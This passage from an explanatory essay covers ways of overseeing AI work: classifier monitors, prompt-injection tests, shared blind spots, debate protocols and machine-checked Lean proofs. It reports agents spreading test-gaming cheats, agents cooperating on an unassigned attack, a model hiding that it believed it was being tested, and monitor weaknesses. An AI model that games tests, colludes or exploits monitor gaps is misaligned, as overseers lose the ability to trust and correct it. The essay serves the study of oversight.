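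A low false alarm rate per action can still produce many refusals. The payroll company Gusto found that about 10 percent of its auto mode sessions included a refusal, and Anthropic cites this as evidence that the classifier is useful. But at a false alarm rate of 0.4 percent, about 10 percent of sessions with 25 harmless actions would include at least one refusal from false alarms alone.

Anthropic later hired Apollo Research to insert synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, Apollo tested it again, partly on attacks Anthropic had never seen. The overall miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent. On the unseen attacks, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, and missed about 2 percent of those the old version had caught. This is good evidence that the changes also helped against attacks Apollo had not shared.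 The tests cannot measure the miss rate in ordinary use, as Anthropic acknowledges, because Apollo designed the attacks to find the classifier's weaknesses.

The comparison of flagged sessions, by contrast, has the advantage of coming from real work. But its rates of serious unrequested harm, 6.3 percent with manual approval and 2.4 percent in auto mode, are shares of the sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged, not of all sessions. If the systems flagged the same share of sessions in both modes, auto mode would look much better. If they instead flagged 1 percent of manual sessions and 3 percent of auto mode sessions, then out of 100,000 sessions of each kind, 63 manual and 72 auto mode sessions would be both flagged and harmful, and auto mode would look slightly worse. In either case, the counts would exclude harm that the systems did not flag.

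Testing a monitor together with its agent can also overstate the monitor's contribution. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to try prompt injection on several agents, with 720 attempts per model. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83 percent succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. But with no monitor at all, an average of only 0.09 percent succeeded against the latest Claude models, so nearly all the resistance came from the models themselves. For GPT-5.6 Sol with full access, the success rate was 19.03 percent. The Auto-review setting, including its sandbox, therefore stopped about 69 percent of the attacks that would have worked. OpenAI's own tests found a much higher rate of 99.3 percent, but they used different attacks and tools, and OpenAI has since updated Auto-review.

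Neither company promises that its monitor will stop everything. Trębacz and colleagues say Auto-review does not protect against a model that deliberately hides its intentions. Anthropic says auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who already checks every action carefully, and it still recommends personal review of high-stakes production changes. The classifier did much better than Anthropic's 1,053 testers, but those testers mostly clicked "approve".

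In October 2026 Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most of its Claude apps. Both monitors decide whether an action is safe and authorised, which is only part of what an approver may have to judge. A monitor of this kind could stop an AI from publishing a finance ministry's tax records, but it would not assess whether the AI's ten-year economic plan was good.

### Monitors that share blind spots

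OpenAI and Anthropic both use their own models to check their agents. At launch, OpenAI's Auto-review ran on GPT-5.4, and the classifier in Anthropic's auto mode ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. A company trains its models on similar data with similar methods, so the monitor may overlook the same things as the agent.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that AI judges favour models that resemble them. Nine models marked other models' answers to difficult questions without having the correct answers. They gave higher marks to models whose mistakes overlapped with their own, even after the researchers controlled for each model's accuracy. For example, a judge from the Qwen family marked a small Qwen model as right 71 percent of the time and a larger Llama model 67 percent of the time. On multiple-choice versions of the questions,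 the Qwen model was right 41 percent of the time and the Llama model 51 percent.

Their measure of similarity extends an older one called error consistency:

k = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is the share of cases in which two models are both right or both wrong, and c_exp is the share expected if their mistakes were unrelated. A k of 0 means that the mistakes overlap only by chance, and a k of 1 means that the models always fail together. If both monitors miss a share m of dangerous actions, the formula gives the share that both miss:

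P(both miss) = m² + k·m(1 − m)

If two monitors each miss 10 percent of faulty outputs and their misses are unrelated, both will miss the same output 1 percent of the time. The second monitor then catches nine-tenths of what the first one misses. When k, the correlation between their misses, is 0.5, the joint miss rate rises to 5.5 percent, and the second monitor catches less than half of what the first one misses.

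Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable. If that continues, two better monitors could together miss more than two weaker ones. Two monitors that each miss 10 percent, with k at 0.2, together miss 2.8 percent. Two stronger ones that each miss 5 percent, with k at 0.8, together miss about 4 percent. These values of k are invented, and the study tested models that are now well out of date on exam-style questions, not on monitoring agents. But the finding gives buyers a reason to ask how often two monitors fail together as well as how often each one fails.

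### Cheating that spreads between agents

A monitor can also catch nearly every violation while the problem gets worse. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the tests was wrong, so correct code would fail it. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the test and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task properly.

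When agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. In teams that shared a record of everyone's submissions, 94 percent of those who saw a teammate's accepted cheat went on to cheat. When the record showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96 to 68 percent.

In one experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and decided whether to accept it. It approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record, nearly all saw it labelled as rejected, yet 59 (34 percent) also cheated. The rejected code still showed them a way to pass the test.

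The same model served as both agent and reviewer in this experiment. It often copied a cheat when it had a problem to solve, but nearly always recognised one when its only job was to judge. This counts against the simplest worry about shared blind spots, that a model will miss in review the cheats it would use itself. It also supports OpenAI's reason for separating the two roles. An agent trained to finish a task has an incentive to get around an approval boundary, while a separate reviewer does not.

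But the spread makes each of the reviewer's mistakes more harmful. Suppose it wrongly accepts one cheat that 15 teammates can see. At the 94 percent rate, about 14 of them will try something similar. If the reviewer missed the first because of a blind spot, it may well miss the rest. Treating the 15 submissions as independent chances to catch the problem would therefore badly underestimate the risk.

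Vaid found that warnings worked best early. When an honest agent warned the team about the faulty test, 20 percent of agents cheated if nobody had labelled the cheat as accepted, compared with 82 percent if the record showed it as accepted. A monitor should therefore finish its checks before other agents can see or build on the work. Removing rejected cheats from the record might also help, but Vaid did not test this.

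Some models may resist the spread of cheating. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. However, Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model, so how models compare may depend on the task. Vaid tested only programming problems and planted the first cheat in most experiments. In his networks of 256 agents, cheating spread on the first problem, but all 3,055 agents that went on to a second problem followed the rule.

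Real cases are harder to interpret. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that OpenAI's agents would probably not have found their shared message board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so the messages may have mostly encouraged agents that were already inclined to cheat. The foundation knows of no evidence that any agent tried to report or stop the others, so an organisation should not rely on agents to police one another.

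### Can AI judge work that is hard for experts?

The evidence for AI monitors is much weaker when outputs must be judged on quality. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Experienced researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test contains 92 pairs of proposals on which the researchers felt strongly confident and the scores differed by at least two points out of five.

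These should have been some of the easier choices, since the researchers saw a clear difference. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with them 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for other researchers. Random guessing would match at least 55 of the 92 labels (60 percent) about 4 percent of the time. If ten models guessed independently, the best of them would do that well about a third of the time, so even the top score is weak evidence that a model can do the task at all.

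Strength in other work did not seem to carry over to this test. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are among the leaders on general tests of AI agents, but both scored near chance here. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) had the impression that OpenAI's Astra 6.2 is very good at pursuing whatever an AI grader will rate highly. If he is right, a weak AI judge would be a poor check on such a model's plans.

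A commenter on the *TASTE* announcement objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. Tests of this kind are also limited because they score models by their agreement with researchers. A model with better judgement than the researchers would lose points whenever it correctly disagreed with them. A low score could therefore in principle come from superhuman judgement, although scores near chance look much more like guessing.

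Models do far better when they can run experiments and see the results. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave models and human experts eight open-ended research problems and a limited amount of computing time. The models designed experiments, received the results and designed more. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, beat the best expert attempts, reaching the same level with less than half the computation. In *rTaste*, by contrast, Kanke (2026) asked models to rank experiments before anyone had run them. Their first choices matched the most valuable experiment more often than a random pick would, but were not shown to be better than taking the experiment they had written first. AI models judged the value of the experiments, so some of the same doubts apply to this result.

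A ten-year economic plan is much more like an untested proposal than an experiment with quick results. A ministry that used an AI monitor to judge the plan would be relying on the monitor's ability to assess untested proposals, which is the ability we have the least evidence for.

### Monitors that look inside the model

Most monitors check what a model writes and does. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, expects this to work less well as models do more of their thinking without writing it down. His team at Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey's team is therefore putting more work into monitors that inspect a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing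 an answer.

A model's activations are numbers that people can't interpret directly. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a way to translate them using two AI models. One turns the activations into a written description, and the other tries to reconstruct the activations from that description alone. Researchers train the two together to make the reconstruction as accurate as possible, which pushes the description to carry information about what the model was computing.

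Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used this method to examine the model and found cases in which it believed it was being tested but did not say so. This matters for oversight because a model that recognises tests could behave well in them and differently elsewhere.

However, the descriptions can be wrong. Training does not directly reward truthful or readable descriptions, and both translating models start as copies of the model they describe, so they could inherit its blind spots. For this reason, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their main findings with other methods.

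Even a perfect monitor of this sort would reveal only what the model represents internally. It might show that an economic planner internally represented its unemployment figures as misleading, which is the kind of latent knowledge ARC wanted to bring out, but it could not reveal a mistake the planner had not detected.

### Who approves the monitor?

People who need an AI monitor because they can't check an AI's outputs may not be able to check the monitor's decisions either. Adding a second monitor to check the first only lengthens the chain of checks, which *Flow-by-Flow* expects to end with a person anyway.

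In OpenAI's own security arrangements, information about what Codex did passes through two AI systems before it reaches people. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes logs that record what users asked for, what Codex did and what Auto-review decided. When something looks unusual, another AI agent reads the logs and passes its analysis to a human security team.

The regress is less serious if people approve the monitor's rules and performance instead of its individual decisions. The default policy for auto mode has more than twenty blocking rules, which a person can read in an afternoon. Customers can edit the rules, add exceptions and say which systems to trust. At OpenAI, administrators also set requirements that ordinary users cannot override. This gives the people who write the policy much of the authority that individual approvers used to have, and makes it easier to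 say who is responsible. But the monitor still has to interpret the rules, and they will not cover every danger.

An organisation can test whether a monitor recognises dangerous actions by planting some, just as it can test a human approver. It doesn't need to understand how the monitor works to do this. If the monitor catches all 300 planted actions, its true miss rate for actions like those is probably below 1 percent. The organisation has to repeat the test whenever the monitor or the agent changes, and keep the test cases out of the monitor's training, as Apollo did with its unseen attacks.

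Planted cases cover only the dangers somebody thought of. People can look for others by auditing a random sample of the actions the monitor approved, but rare failures are hard to find this way. If 1 approved action in 1,000 is dangerous, a sample of 300 has only a 26 percent chance of containing one. A sample of about 3,000 would raise the chance to 95 percent, but the auditor would still have to recognise the danger. She has some advantages over an ordinary approver, because nobody is waiting for her answer and she may already know how the action turned out. She could start with actions on which two monitors disagreed, where mistakes are likely to be more common.

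Disagreements are informative only if the monitors are really different. An organisation could use models from two companies, or show only one of them the agent's explanations. If either monitor can block an action, false alarms add up, so two monitors that each stop 0.4 percent of good actions could together stop up to 0.8 percent. A sandbox differs more from an AI monitor than another AI does, because it applies fixed limits and makes no judgement that an argument could change. In OpenAI's example, the sandbox contained 9,280 of the 10,000 actions before any AI had to review them.

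All these methods depend on somebody being able to recognise a bad case, at least afterwards. People can usually recognise a deleted database or a leaked password. To test a monitor that judges economic plans, a ministry could use old plans whose results are known, but the monitor has probably read about those results in training. The ministry could instead use recent programmes that ended after the monitor was trained, but these would be short, and a good record on them would be weak evidence of how well the monitor can judge a ten-year plan.

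## Adversarial critics with a human judge

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes having two AI systems argue in front of a human judge, each trying to win. The judge only has to understand the point on which they finally disagree. For example, a finance minister who cannot judge a ten-year economic plan might still be able to settle an argument about one line of it.

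"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of choosing a holiday. One AI recommends Alaska and the other recommends Bali, which sounds warmer. The first replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge follows this single line of argument until one side has no reply that it expects to change her mind, without comparing all the beaches, climates and prices. If both AIs are skilled, each has chosen its strongest objection, so the exchange is also evidence about the arguments they left out.

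### From 1,024 steps to one

Suppose the ministry's AI planner forecasts the national debt with a calculation of 1,024 steps, starting from this year's accounts. An adversarial critic says the forecast is wrong. The planner must state the figure it reached after step 512, and the critic must say whether the mistake comes before or after that point. The planner then gives the figure halfway through the disputed half, and the critic chooses again. After ten challenges, one step is left. Perhaps the planner calculated 3 percent interest on a debt of £2,000 billion as £50 billion. The judge does the multiplication, gets £60 billion and rules for the critic.

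If each of the 1,024 steps takes five minutes to check, the judge would need 85 hours to check the whole calculation. With the dispute, she checks only one step, and a calculation of a million steps would need only ten more challenges. She also has fewer chances to make a mistake. If she wrongly rejects 1 percent of correct steps, she would almost certainly reject at least one when checking all 1,024, but the risk is 1 percent when she checks only one.

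The judge checks only one step, but a skilled opponent chose it, and she understands it well enough to judge it on its merits. If the argument contained only one error, a reviewer who checked a step at random would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of finding it. If the step the judge checks is correct, she also learns that an opponent motivated to find an error failed to show her one.

That inference depends on several assumptions:

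- the critic can find a flaw if there is one, and the two AIs are about equally capable;
- each AI gains only when the other loses;
- the question breaks down into parts that the judge can decide correctly;
- neither AI can falsify the evidence it shows her.

Irving and colleagues base their case for debate on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which they treat as a question for experiments. If the claim is false for some kind of question, a judge who spends five minutes on such a debate provides no more assurance than one who just clicks "approve".

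### What a limited judge can decide in theory

Irving and colleagues also compared debate with results from complexity theory, which studies how much computation different problems need. They replaced the human judge with an algorithm limited to polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps it takes grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube. This judge can check any claim in the class NP if it is given a proof. For example, the proof that a number has factors is the factors themselves.

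If two AIs argue perfectly, the same judge can decide any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One such question is whether the first player can force a win in a game of Go with a limited number of moves. Nobody could examine every possible game, but the judge can get the answer by watching two perfect players play one game, which only requires knowing the rules and counting the score.

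If H is the judge's verdict on a question q, the difference is one of alternating claims and objections:

NP: ∃x H(q, x)

Debate: ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …)

The NP line means that some proof x convinces the judge. The debate line means that one side has a claim x₀ such that, whatever objection x₁ the critic raises, there is a reply x₂ that answers it, and so on until the judge decides. Irving and colleagues call this an analogy because the theorem assumes AIs with unlimited computing power and a judge who never makes a mistake.

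"AI Safety via Debate" reports one experiment, which used pictures of handwritten digits. The judge, an image classifier, saw only six pixels of each picture and named the right digit 59.4 percent of the time when the pixels were random. When an honest AI and a lying AI took turns choosing the pixels, and the liar had to name its false digit at the start, the honest AI won 88.9 percent of the games. When the liar could change its answer during the game, the honest AI won 74.4 percent. An approver who uses a critic should therefore make the AI commit to definite claims before the dispute begins.

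### Experiments with language and people

In 2024, Khan and colleagues tested debate on questions about stories that two AI debaters could read and quote from, but the judges could not read. Debate raised human judges' accuracy from 60 to 88 percent and weaker AI judges' accuracy from 48 to 76 percent. The same year, Kenton and others at Google DeepMind tried AI judges on a wider range of tasks. Debate did better than a single AI adviser, but when the debaters had no text hidden from the judge, it did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

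The comparison with a single adviser matters because most sign-off works that way. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the same position as a judge with one adviser. But Khan's results are a weak guide to superhuman outputs. The stories were hidden from the judges, so the debaters knew more but did not necessarily reason better. A quotation can also settle a dispute about a story, but not whether an economic plan will work.

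In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) removed the hidden text. They recruited 507 people for five experiments on ten scientific and technological developments that the public knows little about, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Each person chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and then chose again. About half the participants began with a false belief about the general topic.

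Among people who answered the same question before and after reading a debate, accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. Among those who instead had a single adviser, which argued for the false statement half the time, it fell from 51.3 to 48.8 percent. The improvement from debate is probably real, but the final accuracy is low, since guessing would give 50 percent. Judging from the percentages, the debate group had about 92 people, so their true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 47 to 68 percent. The nine-point difference between the two groups at the end could also be due to chance.

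When the researchers combined several people's answers and gave confident people more weight, accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 percent. Individual judges who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 after a debate were right 75 percent of the time, but only about a quarter of the judgements were that confident. Group discussion after the debate added almost nothing.

AI judges improved less reliably. GPT-5.2 rose from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 79.0 percent, though the fall could be due to chance. Both still did much better than the human judges, probably because they already knew many of the answers. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), which Carro and colleagues cite, found that debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. A ministry therefore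 gains little from a critic that understands the economy no better than the ministry's own economists do.

### How success falls as the gap grows

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated what happens when the overseer is much weaker than the system it oversees. They used Elo ratings, which come from chess. If the overseer has a rating of E_G at some game and its opponent has E_H, then:

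P(overseer wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

A player who is 400 points weaker at the game wins about one time in eleven. The researchers had AI models play four oversight games against one another and measured how skill at each game changed with general ability. They then estimated the overseer's success against a system 400 points ahead of it in general ability:

| Game | What the overseer must do | Estimated success |
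|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the correct side | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify a secret killer among the players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot hidden malicious behaviour in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a fictional AI from escaping its company | 9.4% |

Debate looks far better than the other methods, but a judge guessing at random would score 50 percent. These estimates already assume the best number of intermediate overseers, in a chain where a trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which then supervises the next. The chain fails if any step fails, so five independent steps that each succeed 90 percent of the time would all succeed only 59 percent of the time.

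More encouragingly, in debates about common misconceptions, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. If that pattern held, improving the judge would improve the verdicts even as the debaters became more capable. On another set of questions, though, the judge's ability made little difference. All the players were AI models, so the figures are a poor guide to how a human judge would do. Engels and colleagues also assumed that the debaters would really oppose each other.

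### Which kinds of AI help mislead people

A judge can also get help without a debate. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, examined this using 1,918 sentences from answers by the company's Gemini models. An AI fact-checker judged 87.7 percent of the sentences correctly, while the majority verdict of several people was right for 80.6 percent.

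On the 280 sentences the AI fact-checker was unsure about, it was right 60.5 percent of the time and people were right 71.3 percent of the time. Using the human verdict for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3 percent, and to 91.3 percent when people could see evidence the AI had found. Most combinations of people and AI do worse than the better of the two alone, but here people judged only a seventh of the cases, the ones where they had an advantage.

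The researchers also varied what people saw when they judged these uncertain cases. The table compares each kind of help with no help:

| What people saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search results and quoted evidence | Helped | No clear effect |
| Evidence, explanation and verdict | Helped | Did harm |
| Verdict and confidence score | Helped | Did harm |
| Verdict alone | Helped | No clear effect |
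| Two explanations for opposite verdicts | No clear effect | No clear effect |

People relied too much on the AI when they saw its verdict together with its reasoning or its confidence. When they saw only the evidence, their accuracy rose from 71.3 to 79.3 percent when the AI was right and did not fall when it was wrong. Showing them two opposing explanations, which amounted to a one-round debate, prevented overreliance but didn't help, and Jain and colleagues suspect that people may have ignored the explanations. Because the explanations did not answer each other, the result is stronger evidence against showing an approver two essays than against a real debate.

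As people became more practised, evidence stopped helping them on the uncertain cases, and showing them the AI's full output made them less accurate. In this later round, unassisted people were right 82.7 percent of the time across all the sentences, up from 75.1 percent. An organisation would therefore have to keep testing whether its form of help still works. It would also need cases where people are more accurate than the AI, because if the AI is better than every reviewer even on the uncertain cases, sending those cases to a person lowers accuracy.

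### Flaws that nobody can locate

The halving method works only if the critic knows which half to attack. Barnes and Christiano showed in *Debate update* (2020) that a dishonest debater can often prevent the critic from knowing this.

They illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a much larger number from the same set of challenges as RSA-896. A quick test shows that it has factors, but nobody has found them. If an AI claimed the number was prime, it could split the possible factors up to the number's square root into 1,024 ranges and claim that each range contains no factor. Exactly one of these claims would be false. The critic would know this from the quick test, but to say which claim is false it would have to narrow down where the factor lies, which nobody can do. If it guessed, the dispute would almost always end on a number that does not divide RSA-2048, and the judge would rule for the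 liar.

This is the obfuscated-arguments problem, in which both sides know that the conclusion is wrong but neither can find the flaw. Barnes and Christiano do not think the factoring example would fool a judge for long, because she could learn that finding factors is much harder than testing for them. They worry more about physics problems, which they had people debate. Dishonest debaters could build long arguments in which nobody could find the mistake without examining every step. Honest arguments were also long, and a dishonest critic could always say that they contained an error somewhere, so the two situations looked much the same to the judge.

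The judge could check steps at random, but this works only for some arguments. If a single flaw among 1,024 steps ruins the conclusion, she must check about 970 steps to have a 95 percent chance of finding it. If the conclusion fails only when at least a tenth of the steps are wrong, checking 29 is enough. Barnes and Christiano conclude that debate can support only arguments that are short enough to search or robust enough to survive a few mistakes. This means giving up the hope that debate between AIs with realistic computing power could settle every problem in PSPACE.

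An honest AI can't always avoid the problem by giving its real reasons. An experienced physicist may see the answer to a question at once because she has solved hundreds like it, but a layperson would need a long argument in simpler terms. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* similarly argues that a computation that is short for the AI can become far too long to write out in steps a person can judge.

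*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents a protocol that avoids obfuscation and in which an honest AI can win using only a polynomial number of steps. However, the debaters must write out the whole argument in a form that people could judge. For a large program, this would mean explaining how and why every piece of the code works.

### Estimating doubt instead of finding the flaw

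*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the critic's job so that it no longer has to locate the error. One AI, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, estimates how likely each is to be true. The prover then picks a claim whose estimate it thinks is wrong and says whether the estimate is too high or too low. The two repeat this process on the chosen claim until they reach something a person can judge. The prover earns points only by showing that the estimator was wrong in the direction the prover named.

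In the RSA-2048 example, the estimator could give each of the 1,024 claims a 1 in 1,024 chance of being false. The prover would then have to find an estimate that was clearly wrong, but it can't locate the factor either. For almost any range it picked, the estimate would be off by only about a tenth of a percentage point. Together, these small probabilities give a good reason to reject the conclusion, even though the estimator has not found the flaw.

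An honest prover can lose in the same way if its argument is delicate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require stability. If each smaller claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the chance that the conclusion changes must be no more than ρε:

P(conclusion changes) ≤ ρ · ε

An argument with a low ρ is hard to overturn. If two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, critics must overturn a quarter of the favourable studies to remove the majority, and ρ is 4. If a conclusion needs all 1,024 of its steps and the prover presents them together, ρ is 1,024, and a doubt of 0.1% about each step can be enough to defeat the argument.

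The theorem also assumes that an honest prover can answer every smaller claim it makes, that the person judges the last claim correctly, and that training brings both AIs close to their best strategies. The estimator needs more computing power than the prover, and part of the extra computation grows as 2^(3q), where q is the number of claims in each split. That factor is 64 for two claims and about a billion for ten. A July 2026 revision corrected an error that the definition of stability had caused in the main theorem.

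An honest estimator can defeat a false argument even if the argument is unstable, so the harm from instability is that some correct arguments are rejected too. A ministry would reject some good plans because the people proposing them could not defend them with stable arguments. This is tolerable if the existing policy is acceptable, but harmful if the policy needs replacing. The result is purely theoretical, and experiments are still needed to find out which real questions have stable arguments.

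### Collusion, rhetoric and values

Two AIs could agree not to expose each other. Debate discourages this by making one side's gain the other's loss. But OpenAI's agents cooperated on an attack that none of them had been told to carry out, so making two systems opponents may not stop them from cooperating. A ministry could use a critic from another company, which would also reduce the errors that related models share. Planting known flaws would help less, because a critic that recognised the tests could report those flaws and leave out the rest.

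The judge's weaknesses are a problem even when the AIs are true opponents. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. When the judge saw only the solutions, the model learned to win approval for wrong ones. When a critic argued against each solution, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. The model's best accuracy was 72.6 percent without the critic, 74.7 percent with it, and 77.3 percent when the researchers trained the model on the true answers.

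But in early runs the critic won almost every dispute by writing at great length, which persuaded the judge, so the researchers had to limit critiques to 150 words. They think AIs trained in debate will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers impose restrictions like this one. However, a subtle flaw may take more than 150 words to explain. People have different weaknesses from an AI judge, but Irving and colleagues worried that people might believe whatever fits their existing views, and a skilled debater could learn what those views are.

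Some disputes are about values rather than facts. Suppose the ministry's plan cuts pensions to pay for schools. The critic says pensioners will lose £20 a week. The planner agrees but replies that pupils will gain more than that over their working lives. Both statements are true, so the judge has no smaller step to check and must decide whose interests matter more. Jain and colleagues argue that people are by definition more accurate than AI about human preferences. But one judge's preferences are not the public's, and another judge might protect the pensions.

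A plan also has hundreds of effects, while a debate follows one line of argument. The planner could summarize the overall effect and let the critic challenge any part of the summary. Irving and colleagues think this works when the effects simply add up, but they are unsure whether it works in general. Some arguments may also depend on concepts the judge does not have. She can sometimes check that a step follows logically without understanding all its terms. A program can do this for her if the argument is completely formal, but few arguments about pensions are.

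### Signing off on a dispute

Debate was originally proposed as a way to train AI. People would judge debates while the AI was learning, and afterwards it could answer without an opponent. Nobody would then approve its individual answers. A ministry that wanted to keep sign-off would have to hold a debate on each important output before the minister approved it.

The judge's catch rate would depend on both the critic and her own judgement. If the critic finds the flaw in 90 percent of bad plans and she rules correctly in 80 percent of disputes, she would stop 72 percent of bad plans, far more than the 13.6 percent of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers caught. But a critic trained only to win will object to good outputs too, and she will wrongly uphold 20 percent of those objections. If 99 percent of outputs are good and the critic objects to all of them, she would stop about 27 good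 outputs for every bad one. Experiments that give judges equal numbers of true and false claims hide this problem.

The ratio falls to about 1.4 if the critic objects to only 5 percent of good outputs. Developers could encourage restraint by giving the critic one point for each objection the judge upholds and deducting k points for each one she rejects. Objecting then raises the critic's expected score only if the chance that the judge upholds the objection is above k/(1 + k), or 80 percent when k is 4. However, this rewards objections that persuade the judge, which are not always correct, and the critic would not report real flaws that are hard to explain.

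The minister's responsibility would be narrower than if she had signed the whole plan. She could fairly answer for her ruling that the interest figure was wrong, because she had the means to check it, but not for a flaw the critic never raised. Whoever chose and tested the critic would have to answer for such a flaw, and the record of the dispute would show whether she or they had failed.

Her authority would change less. The plan would still take effect only if she approved it, and if the dispute ended in a choice between pensioners and pupils, she would make that choice and defend it to voters. She could also refuse a plan because the dispute never reached a point she could understand.

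## Machine-checked proofs and tests

The judge of a debate still has to understand one step of the argument. If the argument is completely formal, a program can check every step instead. Proof assistants such as Lean do this. A person or an AI enters a statement and its proof in an exact formal language, and a small core program called the kernel checks that each step follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule of logic. The kernel accepts any valid proof, regardless of who wrote it and even if nobody understands it.

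Abramov (2025), in *The Math Is Haunted*, introduces Lean with a theorem that 2 equals 2. The finished version fits on one line:

`theorem two_eq_two : 2 = 2 := by rfl`

The theorem's name comes first, then the statement "2 = 2", then the proof. "rfl" is short for reflexivity, the rule that everything equals itself. If someone changes the statement to "2 = 3", the rule no longer applies and Lean rejects the proof. Lean also has a placeholder, "sorry", that can stand in for any missing proof, even a proof that 2 = 3. This helps people with unfinished work, but a reviewer has to check that no "sorry" remains at the end.

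### What people still have to approve

The kernel cannot check whether the statement matches what its author meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, the claim that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. An obvious way to write this in Lean uses its "natural numbers", which include 0, and this makes the statement false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

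People would soon notice that mistake, because nobody can prove a false statement. A mistake that makes the statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. If a stray condition required c to be smaller than a, an AI could prove the theorem in a few lines, and Lean would correctly accept a proof that doesn't settle Fermat's problem.

Reading the statement can also take a lot of work. The company Axiom announced a machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. According to Xena, the code for about 38 of these does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but an approver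 who saw only the words "checked in Lean" could easily assume that the code states the main theorem.

A machine-checked proof of a correct statement does not show that an accompanying written proof is correct either. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, point out that an AI translating a written argument into Lean can change the argument until Lean accepts it. They found that the Lean proof released with OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, does not correspond to the written proof. The Lean proof can still establish the theorem, but an engineer who wanted to reuse an intermediate estimate from the written paper could not be sure it had been checked.

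### Seventeen million lines

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns the zeta function, which mathematicians use to study how the prime numbers are spread out. It states that every point where this function equals zero is on one straight line, apart from some well-understood exceptions. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with Claude. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) explains that there was no paper, only Lean code. The code ran to 17 million lines, which would take nearly three years to read at one line every five seconds without sleep.

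The statement is much shorter: for every complex number s where zeta is 0, if s is not −2, −4, −6 and so on, and s is not 1, then the real part of s is ½. A number theorist would recognise the odd-looking condition about 1 as harmless. Zeta has no value at 1 in ordinary mathematics, but Lean gives every function a value everywhere. Neither Alpöge nor Claude chose the wording. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had reported a formal statement of the hypothesis 20 months earlier in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, as part of their work for Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics.

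A day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof against four criteria that Buzzard had published the week before:

1. Experts had vetted the statement in Mathlib.
2. Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors.
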